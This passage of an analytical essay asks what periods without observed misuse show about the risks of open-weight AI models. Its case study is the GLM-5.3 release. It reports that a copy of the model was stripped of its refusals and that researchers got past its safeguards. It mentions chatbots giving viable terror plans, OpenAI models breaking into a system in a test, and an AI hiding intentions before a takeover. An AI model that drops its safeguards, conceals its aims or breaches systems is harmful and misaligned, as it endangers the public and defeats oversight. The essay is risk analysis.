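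Even an insensitive trial can be much better evidence than a year without an epidemic. In this example, finding no significant difference gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.36 for the claim that AI triples the share of beginners who finish the tasks, compared with no effect. It would take more than 80 years without an epidemic to count as strongly against the experts' 1.5% estimate. The two kinds of evidence test different claims, since a beginner who finishes the tasks is still far from causing an epidemic. But if the experts' fears depend on AI helping beginners, the trial tests the reason for those fears far more directly than a year without an epidemic does.

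The trial's other results were less reassuring. Participants with AI found it easier to start tasks and got further through the procedures, even if they did not finish in the time available. These were not the trial's main outcomes, so they are weaker evidence, but they suggest a longer trial might have found a difference. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Some laboratory skills, such as judging whether cells look healthy, may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

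This result is also a reason for caution about tests that people take at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with a scientific or technical background and programming skills did longer computer-based tasks. Such trials are cheaper to repeat when a new model appears, and they can show whether AI helps a novice find and use information, but not whether the same person could keep a cell culture alive.

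Developers also run their own trials, but the results are only as useful as the thresholds used to judge them. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and treated a fivefold improvement as the sign of significant risk. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that the research group Epoch AI noticed a problem with this threshold. People without the model scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%. Unless the scale went above 100%, nobody could have reached the threshold, and a result below it would be no evidence that the model was safe.

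Trial results also go out of date sooner than a lack of observed misuse might suggest. Trials of mid-2025 models don't measure how much later models help, and a model without safeguards may help more than the hosted version that people normally use. For an open-weight release, the most relevant trial would give novices a copy that researchers had already fine-tuned to comply, and compare it with the best tools available without the release.

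### Predictions about a first terrorist attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and others, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack may occur. It covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Casper told Pazzanese that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some laws on advanced AI.

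A clear limit lets people agree on whether the predicted event has happened, but it also excludes a lot. The Oregon poisoning put at least 45 people in hospital, so a similar attack using AI might narrowly fail to qualify. A group that tried to spread anthrax and made nobody ill would not qualify, although its attempt might be the best available warning.

In the interview, Casper said that such an attack would probably involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. A quiet period can't test this claim, because there is no attack to trace to a model, and the claim fits an attack next month as well as one in twenty years. A quiet period can count against a prediction only if the prediction includes a date or a rate, not just a description of how the first attack will happen.

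Investigators could test Casper's prediction after an attack if they identified the model used, which they often fail to do. Someone would also have to rate the safeguards of the main closed models before any attack. Otherwise, if an attacker succeeded with a closed model, many people would take the attack itself as proof that the model's safeguards were poor, and the prediction could hardly turn out wrong.

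Terrorists' use of AI can stay out of public view for years. Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich, in interviews in 2025 and early 2026, that they had begun using AI years earlier. She reports that the group has made AI part of its fighting and daily operations. During those years, an outsider looking for a spectacular AI attack would have found none and might have concluded that the group wasn't using AI.

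The Boko Haram interviews don't show that open weights were necessary. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. If terrorists can get the same plan from a popular chatbot, an open-weight model does little to improve it, though it lets them avoid leaving records with a developer. A fair forecast about open weights would therefore have to predict how many more attacks the release would cause, and by when.

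## Whether past quiet predicts the next model or the worst case

Anyone who forecasts how many attacks a new release will add has to start from the record of older models. Supporters of open release often treat the lack of observed misuse in that record as evidence about stronger models, and about harms much worse than any seen so far. Engineers who certify safety equipment have strict rules for when an older product's record can count toward a new one. Inferring that much worse harms are unlikely is also difficult, because a rare disaster may not appear in a short record even when the risk is real.

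### When engineers accept a record of safe use

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic equipment that keeps machinery safe, such as a sensor that shuts down an overheating boiler. It allows engineers to use a part that nobody assessed under the standard if the part is "proven in use", meaning it has a long record of working safely. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the conditions "very demanding". The user needs a formal system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, a count of the hours each device has run, a history of changes to its built-in software, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable to the old one.

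The standard has four safety levels. At the lowest, a part may fail dangerously no more than about once in 100,000 hours. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives the minimum record for this level as 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which matches the rule of three. At the highest level, where the limit is one failure in 100 million hours, the same rule would require 300 million hours.

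These hours count only if they are a fair sample of future hours, so the product and its use have to stay much the same. Schäbe and Braband write that fixing a bug usually turns a component into a different one. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) reads the standards as requiring an identical software file and chip, and points out that this prevents developers from improving a machine-learning component by retraining it.

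The rule about conditions of use is looser, since the standard asks only for "sufficiently similar" use. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, thinks this is too loose and gives the hypothetical example of a temperature sensor that has run for half a million hours without a failure. A new customer installs it with the same software but newer supporting chips, in a plant that gets extremely hot for a few hours every day. Such heat was rare in the older plants, and operators responded by shutting everything down, which also restarted the sensor. Nobody restarts it in the new plant, so its error log overflows and it fails about every two weeks, although the limit was one failure in ten years.

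The same thing happened to a real rocket, Ariane 5. Engineers reused guidance software from its predecessor, Ariane 4, and tested it less because of its good record. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, which crashed both the main and back-up computers on its first flight in 1996. Ariane 4 flew 116 times. Even if the software worked on every flight, as Schäbe and Braband assume, the rule of three would only put an upper limit of 2.6% per flight on its failure rate. That limit would apply only to Ariane 4's flight path, and the software was certain to fail on Ariane 5's.

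By these standards, the quiet years after GPT-2 and Llama 2 would not be evidence that a new model is safe, because it is a different product and people use it for different work. Schäbe and Braband also require that users can observe and record every failure, which nobody can do for copies running on private computers.

### Carrying confidence over to a new version

A rule that discards the safety record whenever a system changes may be too strict, because experience with the old version usually still has some value. Makers of self-driving cars would especially benefit from a looser rule, since they update their software often.

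Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* how far an accident-free record can justify further driving. Suppose engineers are 92% sure beforehand that their cars have no fault that could cause an accident. After an accident-free year with a constant number of cars, they can be 95% confident that the next five years will also be free of accidents. If the maker had been adding cars at a steady rate since the start, the larger fleet would cover the same distance sooner, and the 95% confidence would last only about 17 months. The use of open-weight models is also growing, so a year without observed misuse supports confidence over a shorter future period than it would if use were constant.

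Their calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. When a maker changes the software, Bishop and colleagues let the old record count in full if the maker can convincingly show that the change doesn't reduce safety. If the new version is at least as safe as the old one, treating them as equally safe can only make the estimate too pessimistic.

Open-weight models usually don't meet this condition. A car maker updates its software partly to prevent accidents, but a developer releases a new model because it can do more. A model that is better at writing and repairing programs is generally also better at breaking into them. Treating a new model as equal to its predecessor therefore makes the risk estimate too low.

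*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component probably can't be used to support a claim about a later one, because engineers can't explain how such components reach their outputs. Two versions may behave alike in every test but differ in a situation nobody tried.

Even in favourable cases, old evidence adds only a limited amount of confidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a self-driving vehicle moved to an easier setting, where 9% of situations are hazardous instead of 14%. With 200 failure-free trials in the new setting and none in the old, engineers can be 84.4% confident that the vehicle is safe enough. Adding 1,000 failure-free trials from the old setting raises this only to about 90%, and more of them would add very little.

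The reason is that doubt about whether the old record applies soon outweighs everything in the record. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put this in a short formula. Let *p* be the probability that a safety claim is right, *q*ₗ the highest accident rate if it is right, and *q*ₕ the highest rate if it is wrong. The expected rate is then at most:

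*p* × *q*ₗ + (1 − *p*) × *q*ₕ

If engineers are 99% sure that a new aircraft will have no more than one accident in a billion flights, but it could have one in a thousand if they are mistaken, the overall risk is about one in 100,000 per flight. That is ten thousand times the rate they claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that they are mistaken. Proving that the rate is even lower if they are right would make no practical difference.

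Suppose older open-weight models have caused 0.1 serious incidents a year. An analyst is 90% sure that a new model is like them, but thinks it could cause 20 a year if it isn't. The expected number is (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 20), or about 2.1 a year. If another decade without incidents showed that the older models cause none, the expected number would fall only to 2.

One quiet month with the new model would be direct evidence about that model and would reduce the analyst's doubt much more. If everyone heard of incidents at once, the chance of a quiet month would be 19% at a rate of 20 a year and 99% at the lower rate. The analyst's doubt would fall from 10% to about 2%, and the expected number of incidents from 2.1 to 0.5. A quiet month would not rule out rates in between, since at five incidents a year, two months in three would be quiet.

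### How soon a stronger model arrives

Waiting for each model to build up its own record is a problem because a stronger model soon replaces it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

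AISI's shorter estimate comes from 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The longer estimate comes from simulated company networks. One of these requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this comparison because it used only a few networks and no one was defending them.

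Epoch AI obtained similar figures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts GLM-5.3's cyber ability level with that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) finds an average gap in general ability of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* argues that the true gap is almost twice what public tests show. If so, defenders have longer to prepare, but open-weight models also have more capability to gain before they match today's closed models.

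Evidence from a quiet period goes out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, so GLM-5.2 was its developer's strongest model for only about two months. Two months with no observed serious incidents give an upper bound of 18 a year if every incident comes to light at once. With the delays typical of espionage, the bound is about 117. People can keep collecting evidence about GLM-5.2, but attackers who want the best help will have moved to GLM-5.3.

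A year without observed misuse across open-weight models therefore mostly reflects abilities that the best models have since surpassed. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The earlier absence of observed misuse, however long it lasted, could not show what would happen once anyone could download a model that capable. AISI also cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

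Because open models trail closed ones, researchers can test today's closed models to learn roughly what people will be able to download in half a year. This is better evidence than the absence of observed misuse so far. The abilities also spread to cheaper machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip catch up with the best models within a year.

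### When the weights stay the same and the danger doesn't

An old model's users change even though its weights don't, so it may not meet the "proven in use" standard. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband roughly estimate that hospitals had used it for about 50,000 treatments without an incident before the first overdose. From that record, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of six overdoses per 100,000 treatments. The actual rate over the next 50,000 or so was about 12 per 100,000.

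One of the machine's faults had been in the software from the beginning. It appeared only when an operator typed an unusual series of commands within eight seconds, which took practice, so the machine became more dangerous as operators got faster.

Attackers are still learning to use open-weight models. A model that could only write a phishing email at release may be able to explore a whole network once someone connects it to an agent framework such as Hermes. Someone may also find better prompts for it or share a version without refusals, and each of these changes increases what attackers can do with the same model.

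Better defences reduce the risk of misuse. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. No model can exploit a flaw once programmers have fixed it and users have installed the fix, but systems that nobody updates stay exposed.

How much a quiet period shows about future risk depends heavily on whether improving tools raise the rate of serious incidents faster than defences lower it. If the rate doubles every year, each year brings as many incidents, on average, as all earlier years together. The upper bound for the coming year then can't fall below three incidents, however long the quiet has lasted. If the rate instead halves every year, the past was more dangerous than the present. Five quiet years are then as strong evidence as about 45 quiet years at today's rate, which would put the upper bound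 at one incident in 15 years.

Nobody knows the trend, and it probably differs by type of harm. An analyst who assumes a constant rate is guessing that improvements in attack and defence cancel out.

### A quiet decade with 10,000 expected deaths a year

Even if models never changed, it would be hard to infer the risk of large harms from the record of small ones. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and otherwise does no harm. It would cause an expected 10,000 deaths a year, yet the chance of ten years without a single death is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Someone who initially thought the technology was equally likely to carry this risk or to be completely safe should still see a 47.5% chance that it carries the risk after ten years without a death.

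If a technology killed 100 people at a time, 100 times a year, it would kill 10,000 people a year, and a month without deaths would all but rule out that pattern. Rarer events that each killed far more people could have the same average toll, but a quiet month would be little evidence against them. The expected deaths may therefore come almost entirely from these rarer events.

Statisticians call harm heavy-tailed when extreme events are rare but still common enough to account for much of the total harm. Deaths in wars and pandemics are heavy-tailed because one event can kill more people than hundreds of others combined, whereas nobody is tall enough to noticeably change the average height of a large crowd.

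In the following invented example, incidents that kill at least ten people happen once a year on average. Each tenfold increase in death toll makes them about three times rarer, and none kills more than 10 million.

| Deaths in one incident | Average wait between incidents | Share of all expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 1.5 years | 0.2% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5 years | 0.7% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 15 years | 2% |
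| 10,000 to 100,000 | 46 years | 7% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 146 years | 22% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 463 years | 68% |

The average toll is again about 10,000 a year, or 100,000 a decade. But in nearly three decades out of four, no incident kills more than 10,000 people, and the toll in those decades averages about 3,000 each. Someone judging the danger from such a decade would underestimate it by a factor of more than 30, even if they counted every death.

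Small incidents can still help to estimate the chance of large ones if both have the same causes. In the example, an analyst who saw seven small incidents and two medium ones in a decade could estimate roughly how much rarer incidents become as they get larger, and extrapolate to large ones. This would not work across different kinds of harm. A year without hospital ransomware is no evidence about the chance of an engineered pandemic, which requires different skills and materials, and probably different people.

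### Harms that would leave nobody to record them

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes a more philosophical argument that the lack of past catastrophes is no evidence at all. "Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers, not to the AI company. Like the fish that Sober's net can't catch, human extinction can never appear in people's own history, however likely it was, because nobody would be left to look. Their past therefore makes such events seem rarer than they are.

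The argument applies only to harms that would leave no observers, or far fewer of them. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would still leave about eight billion to record it, and a ransomware attack would not reduce the number of observers. So the argument is no reason to ignore a quiet period as evidence about hacking, fraud or ordinary terrorist attacks.

Critics reply that survival is evidence of safety even when the alternative is extinction. If 100 worlds are safe and another 100 each have a 50% chance of destroying themselves, all the safe worlds and about 50 of the dangerous ones will survive. A survivor who knows nothing else should therefore think their world is twice as likely to be safe as dangerous. Philosophers disagree about whether people should reason as if they had been picked from such a collection. For open-weight models, the dispute matters only to claims about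 extinction, and a few quiet years would be very weak evidence about those anyway.

### Whether a small disaster would come first

If large harms usually follow smaller ones, the shortage of evidence about catastrophes matters less, because people will get a warning. Scott Alexander argues along these lines in Astral Codex Ten that voters and governments hate preparing for a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has happened. If he is right, campaigning for early action is worth the effort only where waiting for the first smaller harm would be too late.

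He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI is a danger of that kind, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks criminal hacking is different, because governments would step in long before the internet collapsed, though hackers might do billions of dollars of damage first.

Biological terrorism worries him more. He takes some comfort from a list of past attacks by non-state groups, in which the median number of deaths is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person would kill two. Governments would then panic and ban open weights.

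The median is a poor guide to a heavy-tailed harm. If 99 attacks kill nobody and one kills a million people, the median death toll is zero and the average is 10,000. But Alexander's main point is about the order of events, and he raises the best objection himself, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that there might be no attempted attacks in the short interval between modest and extreme uplift.

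With *λ* attempts a year, the chance of no attempts in an interval of *T* years is e^(−*λT*), the same formula as for a quiet period. An attempt must also be recognisable to serve as a warning, and investigators don't always discover that an attacker used AI. The last column of the table assumes that they discover this and report it publicly in half of all cases.

| Attempts a year | No attempt in six months | No attempt in a year | No attempt publicly linked to AI in six months |
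|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 37% | 78% |
| 4 | 14% | 2% | 37% |
| 12 | 0.2% | almost 0% | 5% |

If the interval is six months, a warning is unlikely with one attempt a year but likely with four, unless investigators often miss the role of AI. Alexander expects that AI would make attacks both more frequent and deadlier. If attempts rose steadily from one to four a year over the six months, the chance of no attempts in that time would be 29%. This partly supports him, but a 29% chance of no warning is large when the next event could be a pandemic.

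Alexander adds that hacking alone would attract enough attention to make governments act. It might, because hacking is far more common than biological attacks. But governments might respond by requiring better software security, or by restricting only models with strong hacking skills, and do nothing about biological misuse.

### Acting when the weights are already out

A warning helps only if people can still act on it. A government that bans open weights after a first attack can stop domestic companies from publishing stronger models and order hosts to remove old ones, but it can't delete the copies on private computers. Alexander himself observes that the best open-weight models come from China, whose developers would not be bound by an American ban.

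His argument therefore works best if the model behind the first disaster is only modestly dangerous and nobody has yet released an extremely dangerous one, since the ban can then prevent that release. It works badly if a single model gives modest help at first and much more once people build better tools for it, because the same released weights would enable both the first disaster and the later catastrophe.

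Responding to an attack also takes time. Suppose again that six months separate modest from extreme uplift, and that investigators and lawmakers together need three months to identify the cause and pass a ban. Only an attack in the first three months would then lead to a ban before extreme uplift arrives. With four attempts a year, the chance that none comes in time rises from 14% to 37%, and with one attempt a year, from 61% to 78%. Three months is optimistic, since investigators needed almost 13 months to confirm who had poisoned the salad bars in Oregon and more than six years to confirm that Aum Shinrikyo had sprayed anthrax over Tokyo.

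A late response to hacking can still do a lot of good. Programmers can repair the flaw that attackers used, and hospitals can restore their files from backups. But if someone released an engineered virus, the disease would keep spreading whatever governments did about the model. Measures that don't depend on controlling weights, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would still make the next attack harder.

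### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators estimate the risk of a disaster before the first one happens. In 1978, a review group advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse potentially serious "precursors" as they appeared. The NRC set up a programme to do so in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), the programme's first large study, reviewed plant operators' reports from 1969 to 1979.

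A precursor is an event or condition that could have damaged a reactor's core if something else had also gone wrong. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that staff rank these events by the conditional probability of core damage. Suppose a plant loses its outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. If the other fails once in a thousand attempts, and its failure would damage the core, the conditional probability is one in a thousand. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million.

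The method gets far more information from a period without accidents than the rule of three does. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without core damage. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. If regulators also find 20 precursors, each with a one in 2,000 conditional probability of core damage, these add up to 0.01 expected accidents, or one per 100,000 reactor-years. The second figure is 300 times lower, but it is an estimate, not an upper bound, and it depends on engineers having thought of every way a reactor can fail.

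Precursors can also reveal a trend while the number of accidents stays at zero. The NRC (1999) found that precursors involving back-up water supplies became significantly less common between 1984 and 1997. Plants needed the back-up less often, and it failed slightly less often when needed.

For open-weight models, a near miss would be a case where someone came close to causing serious harm with a model's help and failed for a reason that might not hold next time. The failed attacks that the hacker Unit 42 described ran with DeepSeek may qualify. So may an order for dangerous genetic material that an alert supplier refuses, if the customer had planned the work with a downloaded model. Aum's anthrax attack, which predates these models, was also a near miss, since it failed partly because the group had used a harmless vaccine strain.

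Laboratory results are closer to what the NRC calls conditions, such as a broken pump that an inspector finds before an emergency requires it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes had become public but before users had received them. Nobody was attacked, so the experiment wasn't an incident, but it identified a weakness that recurs whenever programmers publish a fix before delivering it.

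To use near misses as the NRC does, analysts would have to estimate how close each one came to causing harm. If they found five break-ins in a year that each had a 5% chance of shutting down a hospital, they would expect 0.25 shutdowns a year, even if none had happened. If they saw no shutdowns and didn't know about the near misses, they could conclude only that the rate was probably below three a year.

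The estimates would be much rougher than for reactors. Plant operators have to report their failures, but attackers hide theirs and, unlike pumps, learn from them. Engineers also know how a reactor's safety systems fit together, while nobody has a comparable diagram of every way to attack a hospital.

Investigators could at least record what stopped each failed attack. An attack that failed by chance, because an employee happened to notice a strange login, is not evidence that the model is safe. An attack that failed because the model made errors its user could not correct is some evidence, though a stronger model may not make those errors.

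## GLM-5.3: a quiet month and what followed

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that turned software flaws into working attacks almost as often as the closed model Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos had alarmed commentators in April, and several had described what would happen if criminals got hold of it. For more than a month after GLM-5.3 came out, the public saw little sign of what they had predicted, and Nathan Lambert concluded that the warnings had been wrong. Later in October, a run of critical flaws in widely used software made him less sure.

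### The announcement and the release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) lists subscriptions and a paid API as available from launch, so everyone else had to wait only for the weights.

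Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to look for flaws by letting it practise on simulated systems, but still wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June, and every improvement came from further training. A published model can therefore become much better at hacking within about two months if a capable team keeps training it, though few teams have Z.ai's staff and computers.

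Z.ai published its own scores on two tests. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws in source code, and ExploitBench measures how far it gets in turning flaws into working attacks on well-protected software.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | not given | 32.2% |
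| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | not given | 24.4% |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. The ExploitBench column matters more for judging misuse, because a flaw does no harm until someone can exploit it.

Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield" and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. A better example is Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models during a test, after American closed models declined to help. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were out.

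Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best available models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such warnings may overstate the threat. It cites a July evaluation by the American and British AI safety institutes, in which Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. But that evaluation did not cover GLM-5.3, which by Z.ai's figures did far better than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark a month later.

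The weights of GLM-5.3 and a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, followed at the end of August. According to *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026), a group had already posted a modified copy of Flash by 4 September. The group said this copy no longer refused any of the harmful requests in a standard test. By jyn's estimate, the hardware to run Flash would cost $5,000 to $15,000.

These releases weaken one of Lambert's reasons for calm in April, his guess that few people could afford to run an open-weight equivalent of Mythos. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the number he had assumed.

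### Two assessments in September

On 17 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

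Anthropic published its own results on 29 September. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least this much more than half the time, so the result is no reason to think Mythos Preview was better at this task. The Mythos 5 in Z.ai's table is a later and stronger model.

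Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison matters mainly for hosted services, since better safeguards would have only briefly delayed a determined attacker who had the weights.

Anthropic was assessing a competitor, but government testers, including CAISI, reported compatible results. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The later dispute was about how people would use this ability, and how soon.

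### Lambert's inference

On 6 October, about forty days after the weights came out, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos frightening, yet there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. Incidents would clearly have increased, in his view, but existing trends would have accelerated rather than risk suddenly jumping. He said that people who warned about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that current models would cripple computer infrastructure, and that they were "set up to be wrong".

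Blanco summarised the post as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which is a different claim from Lambert's. If attacks had surged but investigators could not name the model behind them, Blanco's claim would still be true and Lambert's false. The distinction mattered that week because, on the day Lambert's post appeared, *US cyber resilience, oversight tested in series of attacks* (Jones, 2026) reported attacks on important American industrial sites. Such attacks count as observed misuse of GLM-5.3 only if someone traces them to the model.

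Some readers objected that nobody had predicted a true disaster. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, answered with three quotations from the week in April when Anthropic announced Mythos:

- Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster".
- Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread, and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".
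- The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software, and added: "It would be chaos." Lambert considers this the most reasonable of the three.

None of these warnings gives a date or a number of incidents. Anthropic's "could" is compatible with any outcome, and the kind of disaster Wiblin had in mind might take a year to unfold. Lambert could call the prediction falsifiable only because he added his own condition that the harm should be obvious within weeks.

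Wiblin and Mowshowitz were also describing what criminals could do with Mythos in April, before most software makers had begun their repairs. By the end of August, selected defenders had been using it to find flaws for nearly five months. A calm September is weak evidence that an April leak would have been harmless, because the same calm would be likely if the defenders' head start had prevented a disaster.

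Brockman's warning is even harder to test against Lambert's view, because both men expected open-weight models to accelerate the threat. They disagree about how much the acceleration matters, and neither said how large it would be.

### What forty days could rule out

If every serious incident involving GLM-5.3 became public at once, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three would be 27 incidents a year. If only 30% ever become public, the bound rises to 91. If those also take six months on average to come to light, the effective exposure falls from forty days to about four, and the bound rises to about 890.

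Nobody has measured the detection probability or the delay for this model, so these figures are illustrative. After correcting for both, forty days without an attributed incident provide as much evidence as 29 hours without an incident would if all misuse were detected and attributed immediately.

The same forty days were much stronger evidence against a forecast of frequent, obvious disruption. If GLM-5.3 caused an average of one unmistakable disruption a week, such as a power cut or a national payment failure, the chance of seeing none in forty days would be 0.3%. The table compares several invented forecasts. In the last column, an observer starts with even odds that the forecast is right or that the model causes no incidents. Each covert break-in is assumed to have a 30% chance of becoming public, with a mean delay of six months.

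| Forecast for GLM-5.3 | Chance of forty quiet days | A 50% belief in the forecast falls to |
|---|---|---|
| One unmistakable disruption a week | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One unmistakable disruption a month | 27% | 21% |
| One unmistakable disruption a year | 90% | 47% |
| One covert break-in a day | 29% | 23% |
| One covert break-in a week | 84% | 46% |

Forty days without reported misuse nearly rule out weekly blackouts, which people would notice, but barely change the probability of weekly file thefts, which can go undetected. Lambert could therefore draw a strong conclusion about immediate mass disruption, but almost none about spying or quiet theft.

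Even the strong conclusion assumes that attackers were ready on the day of the release. If they needed four weeks to connect the model to their tools and choose targets, only twelve days remained for a disruption to happen. At an average rate of one disruption a week, the chance of seeing none in that time rises to 18%. The copy of Flash without refusals appeared within days, so removing the safeguards would not have taken much of the four weeks, but the rest of the preparation might have.

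Saxe's sign of trouble, a surge in total attacks, could also have appeared within forty days. If about 1,000 serious attacks happen in an ordinary year, forty days would contain about 110, and random variation would usually leave the count between 89 and 130. If GLM-5.3 had doubled the rate, the count would have been around 220, far above that range, but a 10% increase would have brought it to only about 121, well within the range. Counting attacks for forty days could therefore have revealed the sudden jump that Lambert denied, but probably not a modest version of the acceleration that he and Brockman both expected.

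### Black October

Two weeks after Lambert's post, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, announced that on 21 October they would publish fixes for two critical flaws, each with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. An attacker could use the flaws to take over the computer running a website.

*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that word of the fix leaked more than six hours early, so for a time attackers could learn about the problem before most sites could fix it. The forum 4chan stopped accepting posts, and several other sites went offline until they could install the fix. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, was soon attacked and briefly went offline. Its staff used Claude to adapt the fix to their older versions of PHP, then tested it with simulated attacks run by models on their own machines.

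Amazon reported that attackers had been using the flaw as early as 17 October, four days before the planned announcement. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The code-hosting service GitLab also disclosed critical flaws, and people began to call the month "Black October".

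The PHP flaws are not evidence that the harm predicted by critics of GLM-5.3 arrived a few weeks late. Researchers found the flaws with closed models and reported them so that the maintainers could fix them. Mowshowitz writes that several groups had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) credits audits with both OpenAI and Google models. The attackers of 17 October may have found the flaw with a model, by hand or through a leak, and the date alone does not show which.

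Events in October weakened one possible explanation for the calm in September, that attackers had run out of serious flaws to find. One of the PHP bugs was 14 years old, and people had noticed it in 2024 without thinking it important. Finding it also no longer took much skill. Dan Lorenc, who helped test the fixes, had heard only that something was coming in PHP. That night his team found the same flaw by giving a leading closed model little more than an instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities.

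Researchers could test whether GLM-5.3 could have done the same by running it on the old PHP code. If it found the flaw as easily, its release would have given this ability to anyone who wanted to use it in private. If it failed, what happened in October would be even less relevant to the dispute about open weights.

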